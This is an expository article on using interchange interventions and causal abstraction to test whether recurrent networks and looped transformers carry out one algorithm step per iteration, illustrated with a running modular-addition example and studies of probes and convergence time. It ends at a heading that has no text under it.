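# Interchange interventions and causal abstraction for testing algorithm steps in recurrent networks

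## Recurrent networks, algorithm steps and swapped states

A recurrent neural network applies the same weights repeatedly to a hidden state, the set of vectors that it passes from one application to the next. Each application is called an iteration. Because the same computation repeats, the network may work like a program running a loop, with each iteration carrying out one step of an algorithm. But a network can also reach correct answers another way, for example by storing its whole input and working everything out at the very end, so correct answers alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

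Interchange interventions test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. An experimenter writes down the algorithm, runs the network on two inputs, copies all or part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and lets the computation finish. The experimenter then compares the network's output with the output the algorithm predicts for the altered run. Causal abstraction, the theory behind the test, defines when agreement between the two makes the algorithm a faithful simplification of the network.

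### Recurrence over a sequence

The older kind of recurrence runs along a sequence. The network takes in one item at a time, such as a word or a digit, and updates its hidden state after each. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write the update as

h(t) = φ(h(t−1), x(t)),

where x(t) is the item at time t and φ is a nonlinear function whose weights stay the same throughout. In the traditional version, φ multiplies the old state and the new item by one matrix each, adds the results and squashes the sum into a fixed range. This overwrites the entire state every time. It also makes long-range connections hard to learn, because the gradient, the signal that drives training, usually shrinks towards zero on its way back through many time steps.

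Two later designs ease the problem by keeping old content and adding new content on top of it. They are the long short-term memory (LSTM), from 1997, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), from 2014. Both use gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. In a GRU the update is

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) · h(t−1) + z(t) · n(t),

where n(t) is the proposed new content, z(t) is a gate, and the multiplication goes entry by entry. Where the gate is near 0 the old entry survives, and where it is near 1 the new one takes its place. An LSTM keeps its memory in a separate vector, the cell state, and exposes only a gated version of it as h(t). De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification*, set out the two in parallel: the GRU has one state vector, the LSTM a cell state and a hidden state.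 Anyone who wants to replace everything that an LSTM carries forward must therefore copy both vectors. If only h(t) changes hands, the old memory stays in the cell and flows into the next step.

### The running example

In the example used from here on, a network starts from a given digit and adds further digits one at a time, keeping only the last digit of each sum (addition modulo 10). Each addition is one task step, meaning one step of the hypothesized algorithm. A task step need not coincide with an iteration of the network, and the test also has to determine whether it does.

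| | Start | After task step 1 | After task step 2 | After task step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 3 | reads 4, total 7 | reads 1, total 8 | reads 5, total 3 |
| Source run | 6 | reads 2, total 8 | reads 9, total 7 | reads 1, total 8 |

The experimenter alters the base run, and the source run supplies the replacement state. Some papers call these runs the recipient and the donor.

The algorithm has one variable, the running total, and one rule for updating it. A GRU that gets every such sum right may well work this way, holding 7 after the first digit of the base run and 8 after the second. It may instead hold the digits 3, 4, 1 and 5 separately and add them only when the answer is due, and it would still answer 3.

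### Recurrence in depth

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, normally sends its vectors once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A looped transformer applies one block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back in as its input. No new item arrives between iterations. The whole input is present from the start, and the repetition runs through the depth of the network instead of along the sequence. If e stands for the input after its conversion into vectors, the update is

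h(t+1) = F(h(t), e).

The hidden state now has one vector for each input position. In the example, e contains all four digits of the base run at once, and the hypothesis would be that the first iteration turns 3 into 7, the second turns 7 into 8, and the third turns 8 into 3.

Looping makes a network deeper by reusing the same layers. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a language model with only eight distinct layers, four of them in the loop. At 32 iterations it unfolds to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The purpose is to let the model compute for longer before it answers without writing more. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate work as text, which a person can at least read, even if it has faults. Huginn does the extra work in its hidden state, which Geiping and colleagues hope captures kinds of reasoning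 that are hard to put into words. This leaves no text of the intermediate work to inspect, which is the main practical reason for wanting a test that works on hidden states directly.

Looped transformers differ in how they use e after the start. In the most basic design, e only sets the initial state, and every later iteration works on the state alone. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, used this design for small models that follow a chain of links from node to node. They added only a learned vector at each iteration to mark its number. Other designs feed the input in again at every iteration, which is called input injection or re-injection. The simplest formula, given in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), is H(t) = Block(H(t−1) + H(0)), where H(0) is the embedded input. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026),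 in *Parcae*, describe a common alternative that concatenates the state and the input and projects the result back to the original size.

Geiping and colleagues justify re-injection by comparing it with gradient descent, which finds a function's minimum by many small downhill moves. If the function depends on some data, each move needs the data again. If a loop receives the data only at the start, its end result depends only on its starting state. Untrained networks with random weights provide some support for this. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that re-injection gave stable behaviour under most ways of normalizing the layers, and that every configuration was unstable without it.

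The benefit of re-injection is less clear in trained models. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained matched pairs of models with and without it. In the models that loop only their middle layers, re-injection raised the score on BBH-CoT, a set of reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, from 48.3 to 54.9, but lowered the score on the MATH500 mathematics problems from 32.8 to 29.2. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), four variants of re-injection all ended with a higher training loss than the same model without it (about 1.90 against 1.78), and the final recipe leaves it out. An experimenter therefore has to check whether the network being tested uses re-injection.

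The difference matters for the test because, as Huang and colleagues note, the state doesn't have to carry everything relevant from the prompt when the input is re-injected. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports an experiment on Huginn that shows how strongly the output can depend on the re-injected input. Partway through a run of sixteen iterations, the re-injected input was swapped for that of a prompt differing in one word. The final output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap came as late as iteration 12, so what the state had built up from the old prompt was not enough to preserve the old answer.

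### Probes and the logit lens

The obvious way to look for the running total is to train a probe, a small classifier, to read it from the state. In the example, we would run the network on thousands of digit strings, save the state after the second iteration, train the probe to predict the total after the second task step, and test it on new strings. Guessing would be right one time in ten, so if the probe does far better, the state contains the total in a form the probe can extract.

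A powerful enough probe can also find patterns in noise, so experimenters train a second, control probe on randomly assigned labels. The usual measure, selectivity, is the real probe's accuracy minus the control's, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of neural networks.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's own output layer to an intermediate state to show which answer the network would give if it stopped there. Ideally, it would show an 8 after the second iteration of the base run. But the lens can miss a total that is present, because the intermediate state may store it in a different format from the one the output layer can decode.

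Both tools establish at most that a value is readable. Barez and colleagues class them as correlational and note that a state can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. This probably happens in the chain-following models of Sesodia and colleagues. The logit lens never showed a model giving more than 10 percent probability to nodes it had already passed, but a probe could still decode each passed node for about two more iterations, with at least half its peak selectivity. The old nodes seem to fade slowly from a state in which only the current node still affects the output. Because the lens also only reads the state, this result strongly suggests but doesn't prove that the old nodes are unused. In the running example, the state after the second iteration might likewise contain both 8 and a fading 7, and a probe for the 7 would succeed even though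 the remaining step doesn't need it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested whether the information probes can read from a network is the information it uses, in an image network that counts objects. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from the vectors at the objects' positions with over 90 percent accuracy, yet replacing those vectors with ones from an image with a different count left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did poorly, but replacing the vector of a single object could flip the answer from 1 to 2. Their tentative explanation is that by the last layers the network has already moved the count to the separate vector from which it takes its answer, and no longer uses the copies elsewhere. They studied one network on a synthetic task, with 20 image pairs, but a single clear case is enough to show that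 a probe's success does not prove that the network uses a value, nor does its failure rule that out.

A probe may also pick out the wrong part of the state even when the network uses the value. In a toy transformer studied in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their target, but changing the state along the directions they found did not have the expected effect on the output. This failure remained even when the probes were fitted on every possible input. Probes with a penalty on large weights, tuned by the effect of such changes, mostly found directions that the network did use.

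### The swap

The remedy is to change the state and see how the answer changes. In the example, the experimenter runs the source input and saves the state after the second task step, when the total is 7. The experimenter then runs the base input to the same point, where the total is 8, overwrites all of its state, or just the part that supposedly holds the total, with the corresponding saved values, and lets the run continue. The only remaining digit is 5. If the network adds that digit to the total in its state, it should now answer 2, the last digit of 7 + 5. This is the counterfactual prediction. The unaltered base run answers 3 and the source run answers 8, so 2 matches neither. One correct prediction could still be luck, since there are only ten possible answers, so a real test uses many pairs of inputs. Swapping a leftover value leaves the answer at 3, even if a probe can read that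 value well.

Researchers developed the method around 2020 and 2021. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) wrote a short algorithm for inferences involving negation and intervened on the language model BERT to test whether it used the algorithm's one intermediate variable. They found that it did on large subsets of their data. Work on causal abstraction from 2021 onwards turned this into a general theory. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) included activation patching in this theory, a closely related practice that copies internal values from one run of a network into another.

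How strongly an answer of 2 supports the running total depends on how the digits reach the network. If the experimenter copies the entire state of a GRU after the second digit, the altered run is identical to an ordinary run that starts at 6 and reads 2, 9 and 5. Any accurate GRU will then answer 2, including one that stores all its digits and adds them at the end, so the swap has to be confined to the part of the state that supposedly holds the total. In a looped transformer without re-injection, copying the state at every position copies the source run's last digit as well as its total, and the network will answer 8 whatever its algorithm. Sesodia and colleagues avoided this by copying the state only at the positions where the answer comes out, which left the base run's list of links in place elsewhere. With re-injection, the 5 can still come from the base run's own e while the 7 comes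 from the copied state. An answer of 2 is then evidence for the running total, and an answer of 3 suggests that the last iteration used e but not the copied total.

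## Stating what it means for an iteration to carry out a step

To say that a network's second iteration performs the second addition, an experimenter needs a description of the network and of the algorithm, such as a causal model of each, in which single parts can change while the rest stay as they are.

### Causal models and hard interventions

Geiger and colleagues define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one mechanism per variable. A mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables, its parents. In the running example, the variables are the start s(0), the digits x(1), x(2) and x(3), and the totals s(1), s(2) and s(3), all with values from 0 to 9. Each total has the mechanism

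s(t) = T(s(t−1), x(t)),

where T adds two digits and keeps the last digit of the sum. The answer is s(3). A solution is a set of values that satisfies every mechanism at once. Given the start and the digits, this model has exactly one, and in the base run it gives s(0) to s(3) the values 3, 7, 8, 3.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Setting s(2) to 7 in the base run removes its dependence on s(1) and x(2) and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, so the totals become 3, 7, 7, 2. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose constant comes from another run, here the source run's total of 7.

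The network is a causal model too, with one variable for every number it computes. Unrolling the loop gives each iteration its own copy of the hidden state, h(1), h(2) and h(3), and all the copies share the mechanism h(t+1) = F(h(t), e). In a GRU, the next digit x(t+1) takes the place of e. An experimenter can set h(2) and let the network compute h(3) from it. This would be impossible with a single variable h, because its mechanism would be h = F(h, e). The variable would be its own parent, and setting it would fix it for the whole run.

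### Alignments

An alignment matches parts of the network to variables of the algorithm. It includes a partition, which sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping cells, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for everything left over. Each cell except the leftover one also has a value map, which translates the cell's contents into a value of the matching variable.

Suppose a GRU has a state of 64 numbers, and the hypothesis is that the first 16 hold the total. The cell for s(2) then consists of the first 16 numbers of h(2), and the cell for s(3) of the first 16 numbers of h(3). The other 48 numbers at each iteration are left over. After a rotation of the state, a cell can also consist of directions instead of single numbers. The value map sends patterns of 16 numbers to digits. It may be undefined for some patterns, but at least one pattern must map to each digit. *The Non-Linear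 Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) fixes the value maps for the inputs and the output, so that inputs keep their own values and the output map picks the answer with the highest score.

Geiger and colleagues derive the maps in between from ordinary runs, so nobody has to write them by hand. When the network has started from 3 and read 4 and 1, the algorithm's total is 8, so the pattern in the cell at that point counts as an 8. But if the 16 numbers recorded only whether the total is odd or even, then 3, 4 and 5, with a total of 2, would leave the same pattern as 3, 4 and 1. That pattern would have to mean both 2 and 8, so no value map would exist, and the hypothesis would fail for this cell before anyone swapped anything.

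The map may, however, assign several patterns to the same digit. For example, the network might represent 7 slightly differently after 3 + 4 than after 6 + 2 + 9. Assigning both patterns to 7 amounts to predicting that exchanging one for the other will not affect any later total.

### Constructive abstraction

The alignment also translates interventions. Writing a new pattern into a whole cell corresponds to setting the algorithm's variable to the value of that pattern. Changing half a cell, or any of the leftover numbers, has no counterpart in the algorithm, so no prediction follows. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a counterpart,

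τ(Solve(L with i)) = Solve(H with ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, Solve gives the solution, ω translates the intervention, and τ applies all the value maps. To compute the left side in the example, we write the pattern for 7 into the first 16 numbers of h(2), let the GRU read the 5, and translate every cell. The totals must be 3, 7, 7, 2. The equation therefore holds only if the intermediate totals are right as well as the final answer, whereas interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score, compares only the outputs.

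Researchers have proposed several competing definitions of causal abstraction. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, trace many of them to the rule that computing with the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then computing with the algorithm. The definitions differ mainly in which computations the rule must cover.

### The condition for one step per iteration

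For a loop, the natural computation to compare is a single iteration. Let m be the map that reads the total from the state. In the GRU, m looks at the first 16 numbers and ignores the rest. Now write any translatable pattern into the total's cell at iteration t. The algorithm has s(t) = m(h(t)), and its next total is T(s(t), x(t+1)). The network's next state is F(h(t), e), from which m reads a total as well. Constructive abstraction requires the two totals to be equal, so

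m(F(h, e)) = T(m(h), x),

where x is the next digit. Running an iteration and then reading the total must give the same digit as reading the total and then doing the addition.

If this condition holds at every iteration, m(h(0)) = s(0), and the output is m(h(3)), then predictions across several iterations follow from applying the condition repeatedly. Suppose the experimenter sets the total after the first iteration of the base run to 8. The condition gives 8 + 1 = 9 after the second iteration and the last digit of 9 + 5, which is 4, after the third. These are the same totals as the algorithm produces. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same requirement to define when a simplified state preserves the dynamics of the original system.

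Where x comes from depends on the network. A GRU receives each digit when it needs it. A looped transformer with re-injection receives all the digits every time, so something in its state (or a marker for the iteration number) has to indicate which one is next. Without re-injection, the digit itself must be in the state, and the condition becomes

m(F(h)) = T(m(h), r(h)),

where r reads the next digit from the state. A swap must then change what m reads without disturbing what r reads. The leftover cell can thus contain information that the computation needs, even though it stands for no variable of the algorithm.

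The condition compares single steps, so it has the same form as a stricter kind of abstraction that Lorenz and Tull call mechanism-level. They prove that, in deterministic models such as neural networks, a constructive abstraction extends to this level only if the cells influence each other only along the algorithm's arrows. In the running total, s(1) affects s(3) only through s(2). In the GRU, the cell for s(1) could also influence the cell for s(3) through the 48 leftover numbers of h(2). If that influence changes the pattern in the cell for s(3) but never the digit the pattern stands for, the algorithm can still be a constructive abstraction, but not a mechanism-level one.

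The condition is also only as strict as the limits on m. Suppose a GRU stores the digits 3, 4, 1 and 5 separately. If m can take the whole state as input and add up the stored digits, this network satisfies the condition too, even though m does all the adding. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under weak assumptions, any network fits any algorithm if the maps have no limits at all. One safeguard is to also write the rival hypothesis, that the network stores the digits separately, as a causal model. Replacing the stored 4 with a 2 changes the digit-storing network's answer from 3 to 1, whereas a network that keeps only the total has no stored 4 to replace.

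### Why ordinary runs are not enough

A network can meet the condition on ordinary runs without carrying out the step. Suppose it works out each new total from stored digits and writes the correct total into the cell at every iteration. Then m(h) and m(F(h, e)) are both correct totals, so the condition holds on every ordinary input.

Suppose we write the pattern for 7 into the cell after the second iteration of the base run. The network adds its stored digits 3, 4, 1 and 5 and writes 3 into the cell. The condition fails because T(7, 5) is 2. On ordinary runs the cell always matches the rest of the state, so the next total is the same whichever of them the network uses. The swap makes them differ, so the next total shows which one it uses.

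How many altered states the condition must cover depends on the definition. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the strict version requires the network and the algorithm to agree under every compatible intervention, including ones that no pair of inputs generates. Lorenz and Tull also define a weaker interchange abstraction, which covers only cell contents that some input produces. The value maps that Geiger and colleagues derive from ordinary runs have the same limit, since they are undefined for any other contents.

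Even under this limit, the swap may produce a state that no single input leads to, because h(2) then combines 16 numbers from the source run with 48 from the base run. One iteration later, the total's cell may contain a pattern that no ordinary run produces, and the derived map can't translate it. Strictly speaking, the abstraction then fails even if the final answer is right. Scoring only the outputs avoids this problem but makes the test weaker.

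### Several steps per iteration, or several iterations per step

If each iteration performs two additions, the condition becomes

m(F(h, e)) = T(T(m(h), x), x′),

where x′ is the digit after x. For k steps, T appears k times. The totals in between have no cell in the hidden state, so the experimenter drops them from the algorithm, and swaps between iterations can't test them. A looped transformer that did all three additions in one iteration would leave no intermediate total between iterations to swap. The experimenter would have to look between the layers inside the block.

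A step can also take longer than an iteration. If it takes two, the condition is

m(F(F(h, e), e)) = T(m(h), x),

and the state halfway through belongs to the leftover cell. *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) contains a clear case. Its proof constructs a recurrent network that imitates the repeated application of another network with L layers, and each application takes L iterations. In the first version of the construction, the recurrent network outputs the positive part of the result at every L-th iteration and zero at all the others. An experimenter who expected one step per iteration would find nothing most of the time, and might reject a hypothesis that has the right algorithm and only the wrong timing.

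### Steps spread over positions

In a looped transformer, the total may also move from one position to another. After the second task step it might sit in the vector at the position of the 1, and after the third in the vector at the position of the 5. The condition then needs two maps,

m′(F(h, e)) = T(m(h), x),

where m reads the old position and m′ the new one. If the network keeps copies of the total at several positions, and later iterations can use any of them, all the copies belong in one cell. Replacing a single copy changes only part of that cell, so an unchanged answer would not count against the algorithm.

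Different positions might also work in parallel. In the base run, one position could compute 3 + 4 = 7 while another computes 1 + 5 = 6, and the second iteration could add the results to get 3. This algorithm has different variables and different counterfactual predictions. In the source run, the last two digits are 9 and 1, which give 0. Swapping that 0 into the base run in place of the 6 should produce 7 + 0 = 7. Copying the source run's running total into the base run at the same step gives 6, 4, 2 or 8, but never 7, so an answer of 7 would favour addition in pairs.

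### Loops that settle

Some loops reach a fixed point, a state h* that further iterations leave unchanged, so that h* = F(h*, e). Putting h* into the commuting condition gives m(h*) = T(m(h*), x), so the algorithm's state must also stop changing. Sorting can reach such a state, but running addition can do so only if all further digits are 0.

Geiger and colleagues use bubble sort as an example. This algorithm compares the first two entries of a list, swaps them if the left one is larger, moves on to the next pair, and repeats the pass until no swaps are needed. Starting from 3, 2, 1, the first pass gives 2, 1, 3 and the second gives 1, 2, 3. Later passes leave the list unchanged. The causal model has a row of variables for each pass, containing the list entries, the outcomes of the comparisons and the values that the pass carries along. It has infinitely many rows and columns, so it covers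 lists of any length and any number of passes. It has no cycles, because dependencies run only from left to right within a row and from each row to the next.

Geiger and colleagues then simplify the model in three stages:

1. They drop the comparisons and the carried values. Each pass now turns one list directly into the next.
2. They merge each place in the list across all passes. In the example, the first place becomes a single variable with the value 2, 1, 1, 1, …, the second has the value 1, 2, 2, 2, …, and the third 3, 3, 3, 3, …. Only certain histories fit together as a run of bubble sort, so each of these variables now depends on the others, and the model is cyclic.
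3. They replace each history with the value on which it settles, here 1, 2 and 3.

Any sorted list is a solution of the resulting cyclic model, and the input determines which one applies. A natural way to interpret cyclic equations in general, given in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025), is to treat them as update rules and look at the fixed points they lead to.

The final model is a correct abstraction of bubble sort, but it no longer contains the passes, so any other sorting method would fit it equally well. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) shows that systems that change continuously can likewise have different dynamics but identical causal models of their equilibrium. If a looped transformer settles on a sorted list, a match at the fixed point therefore doesn't show which sorting algorithm it used. Identifying the algorithm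 requires testing the iterations before the network settles.

Settling also affects what a swap can show. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) proves that a linear loop with constant outside input, in which differences shrink at every iteration, has an exact abstraction to a model of its equilibrium. The proof covers interventions that hold a variable at its new value at every time step. A swap changes the value only once. The difference is visible in a loop with two numbers:

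u(t+1) = 0.5 · u(t) + 3 and v(t+1) = 0.5 · u(t).

Suppose a loop updates two values, u and v, and settles at u = 6 and v = 3. If we set u to 10 once, v rises to 5 at the next iteration, then falls to 4 and 3.5 and returns towards 3. If we hold u at 10, v stays at 5. If we swapped u once and checked v only after many iterations, we might wrongly conclude that u has no effect on v. When a swap leaves the answer of a settling loop unchanged, the network may not use the value, or it may have had time to recover. Swapping closer to the end, or holding the new value in place, helps to tell which.

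### Exact and approximate abstraction

Under the definitions so far, a single wrong result refutes the algorithm. Trained networks make occasional mistakes, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, which gives a score. The experimenter chooses a way to compare the network's translated result with the algorithm's, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that combines the comparisons into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy is the version that checks whether the outputs are equal and averages the results.

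These choices greatly affect how similar two procedures appear. One of their examples amounts to adding two digits with and without dropping the tens. The two sums differ by 10 for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so the procedures match exactly on 55 percent of pairs, with an average gap of 4.5 and a worst-case gap of 10. If the experimenter drew only pairs that add up to 9 or less, the procedures would look identical.

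A score below 100 percent also leaves open which algorithm the network implements. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) observe that a network with one consistent error may exactly implement a variant of the algorithm that includes the error. An example would be a GRU that adds correctly except that it computes 7 + 5 as 3. They suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the error, may still be the better explanation, partly because simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction. Calling the 3 a mistake presupposes that the network is trying to add, or at least that addition is the right standard for it.

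### What matching outputs leave undecided

The simplest causal model of a network has only an input and an output. It is an exact abstraction of every network that always answers correctly, because it has no intermediate variables for the network to match. In the running example, it fits the GRU that adds as it goes, the GRU that stores its digits until the end, and the transformer that adds in pairs.

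The same article describes two circuits that compute the same function in different ways. Both take two pairs of binary inputs and answer yes if the values match in both pairs or in neither. The stepwise circuit checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. The direct circuit computes the answer from all four inputs at once. It also checks whether the first pair matches, but no later part of the circuit uses the result. The circuits give the same answer on all 16 possible inputs, and a probe could read whether the first pair matches from either one. Reversing that value always flips the stepwise circuit's answer but never changes the direct circuit's answer.

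## Finding which steps happen at which iteration

Suppose a looped transformer keeps a running total but needs two iterations for its first addition. After the second iteration, the total is 7 in the base run and 8 in the source run, both one step behind. An experimenter who expects one addition per iteration copies the source total into the base run at this point and predicts an answer of 2. The network adds the remaining digits 1 and 5 to the copied 8 and answers 4. The test fails even though the algorithm is right, because the assumed timing is wrong. If the network had finished all three additions by then and moved the answer elsewhere, the same swap would have left the answer at 3.

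The experimenter therefore first needs a schedule of how many task steps are complete after each iteration. In a GRU, the input determines much of this schedule, since the network can't add a digit before reading it. In a looped transformer, all the digits are present from the start, and nothing in the design ties an addition to a particular iteration. Readings from ordinary runs are enough to work out the schedule and decide where to swap, because they can show when a total appears, even though they can't prove that the network uses it.

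### A staircase of intermediate nodes

Sesodia and colleagues measured such schedules in their chain-following models. Each prompt lists the links of a cycle of 16 nodes in shuffled order, then gives a start node and a number of hops. In one example, the walk starts at node 3, passes through nodes 11, 6 and 2, and ends at node 9 after four hops. Training never used the intermediate nodes as targets.

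A separate linear probe for each layer and hop predicted the node from the vector just before the answer. Control probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 19 percent accuracy, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. A node counted as readable if selectivity was at least 0.5.

In a model that applies a block of four layers eight times, the nodes became readable in the order the walk visits them. On four-hop questions in one training run, the first node became readable at layer 8 (counting each pass through a layer separately), the second at layer 11, the third at layer 15 and the answer at layer 16.

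Depth alone doesn't produce this pattern. Sesodia and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer with 32 distinct layers, which does the same number of layer computations as the looped model. At the looped model's learning rate, it failed in all five training runs. At a lower rate it succeeded in four of five, but in the three runs they probed, the nodes became readable late and almost together, all from layer 25 on except for one at layer 17. Adding a training loss at layers 8, 16 and 24 gave this network a staircase too, but with uneven steps. The probes could detect only linear codes at one position, so the first 24 layers may have done part of the computation at other positions or in nonlinear codes. Even so, an experimenter who assigned the steps of the walk evenly across the 32 layers would mostly have swapped states that did not yet contain the node in question.

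The probes also help decide which algorithm to hypothesize. On a cycle of 16 nodes, twelve hops forward lead to the same node as four hops back. In a model with sixteen iterations, probes read all twelve nodes of the forward walk with a peak selectivity of at least 0.92, while the three nodes on the short way back peaked at 0.29. The hypothesis for this model should therefore be a forward walk, although a backward walk would give identical answers.

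### More, as many or fewer iterations than hops

The number of hops per iteration depended on how many iterations the model had. On eight-hop questions, Sesodia and colleagues found the following:

| Layers in the block | Iterations | Progress of the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per iteration in two of three runs, finished by iteration 12 |
| 4 | 8 | About two iterations for the first hop, later two hops within one iteration, finished by iteration 8 |
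| 8 | 4 | Several hops within single iterations, finished in iteration 4 |

Each row needs a different version of the algorithm. If the network has spare iterations, the algorithm needs a stopping rule, so that a step taken after the last hop leaves the node unchanged. If the network starts slowly, the first hop takes two iterations, as in the example above. If several hops share an iteration, the algorithm has to treat them as one step, as described earlier.

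The third run of the sixteen-iteration model has no usable schedule. It answered 99 percent of the eight-hop questions correctly, but a linear probe could not read the nodes of hops 2 to 7 at any iteration. The model may encode these nodes in a way that the probe misses, or it may reach the answer in another way. The schedule of the other two runs can't be used for this one, even though all three share the same design and training procedure.

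The logit lens would have been a poor substitute for probes, because it showed the current node in only one run for each number of iterations and showed only the answer in the others. However, probes also detect the fading nodes that the walk has already passed, so the first iteration at which a node becomes readable indicates the schedule better than the full range of iterations at which it stays readable.

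### Convergence time

If a task requires an answer at every position, the schedule can be read from the network's outputs without probes. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses group word problems for this reason. A group is a set of operations that can be chained and undone, such as the 24 ways of rearranging four objects. The network reads a sequence of operations and must output the combined effect of all operations so far at each position. Addition modulo 10 is also a group. In the base run, the input 3, 4, 1, 5 would require the outputs 3, 7, 8, 3.

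Zhang and colleagues let the network run for T iterations and decode the output at every position after each one. The convergence time of position i in an input of length n is

τ(n, i) = the smallest k for which y(i, t) = y(i, T) at every t ≥ k,

where y(i, t) is the output at position i after iteration t. Suppose the outputs at the position of the 1 are 8, 2, 8 and 8 over four iterations. The convergence time is 3, because the first 8 didn't last. The measure covers only inputs that the network solves.

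What matters is how the longest convergence time grows with the length of the input:

| Growth | Iterations for 8 inputs | Iterations for 64 inputs | Likely algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same at both lengths | The same at both lengths | A shortcut that computes all totals together, or gradual refinement of a guess |
| Logarithmic | 3 | 6 | A parallel scan, which joins neighbouring stretches so that their length doubles each time |
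| Linear | 8 | 64 | One total after another |

The figures in the last two rows assume the simplest case, with one doubling or one new total per iteration. For linear growth, the experimenter can keep the running total as the algorithm's variable. For logarithmic growth, the variables should be sums over stretches of the input, as in the pairwise addition described earlier. A shortcut with constant growth may leave no intermediate totals between iterations, in which case the algorithm would have only an input and an output.

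To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues built a case where the order of computation was known. They revealed one new input per iteration, so the network had to work serially, and convergence time grew by exactly one iteration per position. On ordinary inputs, the measure gives only the latest point by which a computation must have finished, since the network may have computed the result before the output layer can decode it. They therefore draw conclusions about the algorithm only for models in which altering the state confirmed the schedule.

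We can learn little about the steps from iterations after convergence, as with the settled loops described earlier. In 50 small models with enough solved examples, skipping a single iteration never made a correct answer wrong. Yet performance on longer inputs ranged from complete failure to complete success in the population these models came from.

### How training sets the pace

The models that learned these problems mostly worked serially. The correct outputs spread along the sequence at a nearly constant speed of v positions per iteration. This was not the only option, since some of the groups allow a solution with a fixed number of steps, and a parallel scan would work for all of them. The speed closely followed the training set-up:

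v ≈ training length / training iterations.

For the group of 24 rearrangements, models with two iterations per input advanced 0.51 positions per iteration. Models with one iteration per input advanced 1.00, those with one iteration per two inputs advanced 2.00, and those with one per four advanced 4.00. Across 23 models, Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.98, where 1 would mean exact proportionality. Retraining suggests that the number of iterations itself causes the difference in speed. When they further trained models that advanced one position per iteration, this time with fewer iterations, the speed rose to 2.0 on one group and 2.4 on another.

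The relation has limits. On a group with 60 elements, models that needed four positions per iteration managed only about 2.5. On parity, where the network reports whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones, the speed never fell below about 1 to 1.5, however many iterations were available. Zhang and colleagues say that v follows the ratio only within a lower and an upper bound, both of which depend on the task. They also note that they haven't shown that training avoids faster solutions, since they didn't search for any.

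Models whose iterations grew only with the logarithm of the input length had a different ratio of inputs to iterations at each length. On the 24-element group, the small models settled at about two positions per iteration, but needed four to finish 32 inputs in 8 iterations. At two positions per iteration, 32 inputs should take 16 iterations. Consistent with this, accuracy averaged over positions rose from 69 percent after 8 iterations to 97 percent after 16, but it fell to 78 percent after 48. Extra iterations can therefore let an unfinished computation complete, but too many can damage the result.

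Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) provide another example with a ratio of one in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*. They trained a looped transformer on parity and took its answer after as many iterations as there were bits. On the alternating input 0, 1, 0, 1, its state cycled through four clusters. Processing one bit per iteration would produce this cycle, because the running parity goes 0, 1, 1, 0 and then repeats. But so would a counter that restarts after every four iterations, so this input can't distinguish the two. Somewhat stronger evidence comes from ordinary 40-bit inputs, where a lookup from the four clusters to parity was right about 93 percent of the time.

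The ratio is a useful first guess, but to apply it we need to know how many steps the training task actually required. Sesodia and colleagues trained their eight-iteration model on walks of up to 15 hops, which suggests nearly two hops per iteration, but the model took about one. If it can walk backwards when that is shorter, no question needs more than eight hops, and the ratio becomes one. However, they checked the direction of the walk only in the sixteen-iteration model.

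The training loss can also change the schedule. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, trained models to memorize facts about fictional people, such as their employers and birth cities, and measured how well a trained readout could recover them after each iteration. In models with eight iterations, the readout reached 95 percent of its final score after about 3.9 iterations for 20,000 people and 6.7 for 100,000. When training applied the loss after every iteration, with a separate output stage for each, the facts were almost fully readable after the first iteration. The task and the number of iterations were the same, so an experimenter could not have used them to work out where to swap.

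### Schedules that vary

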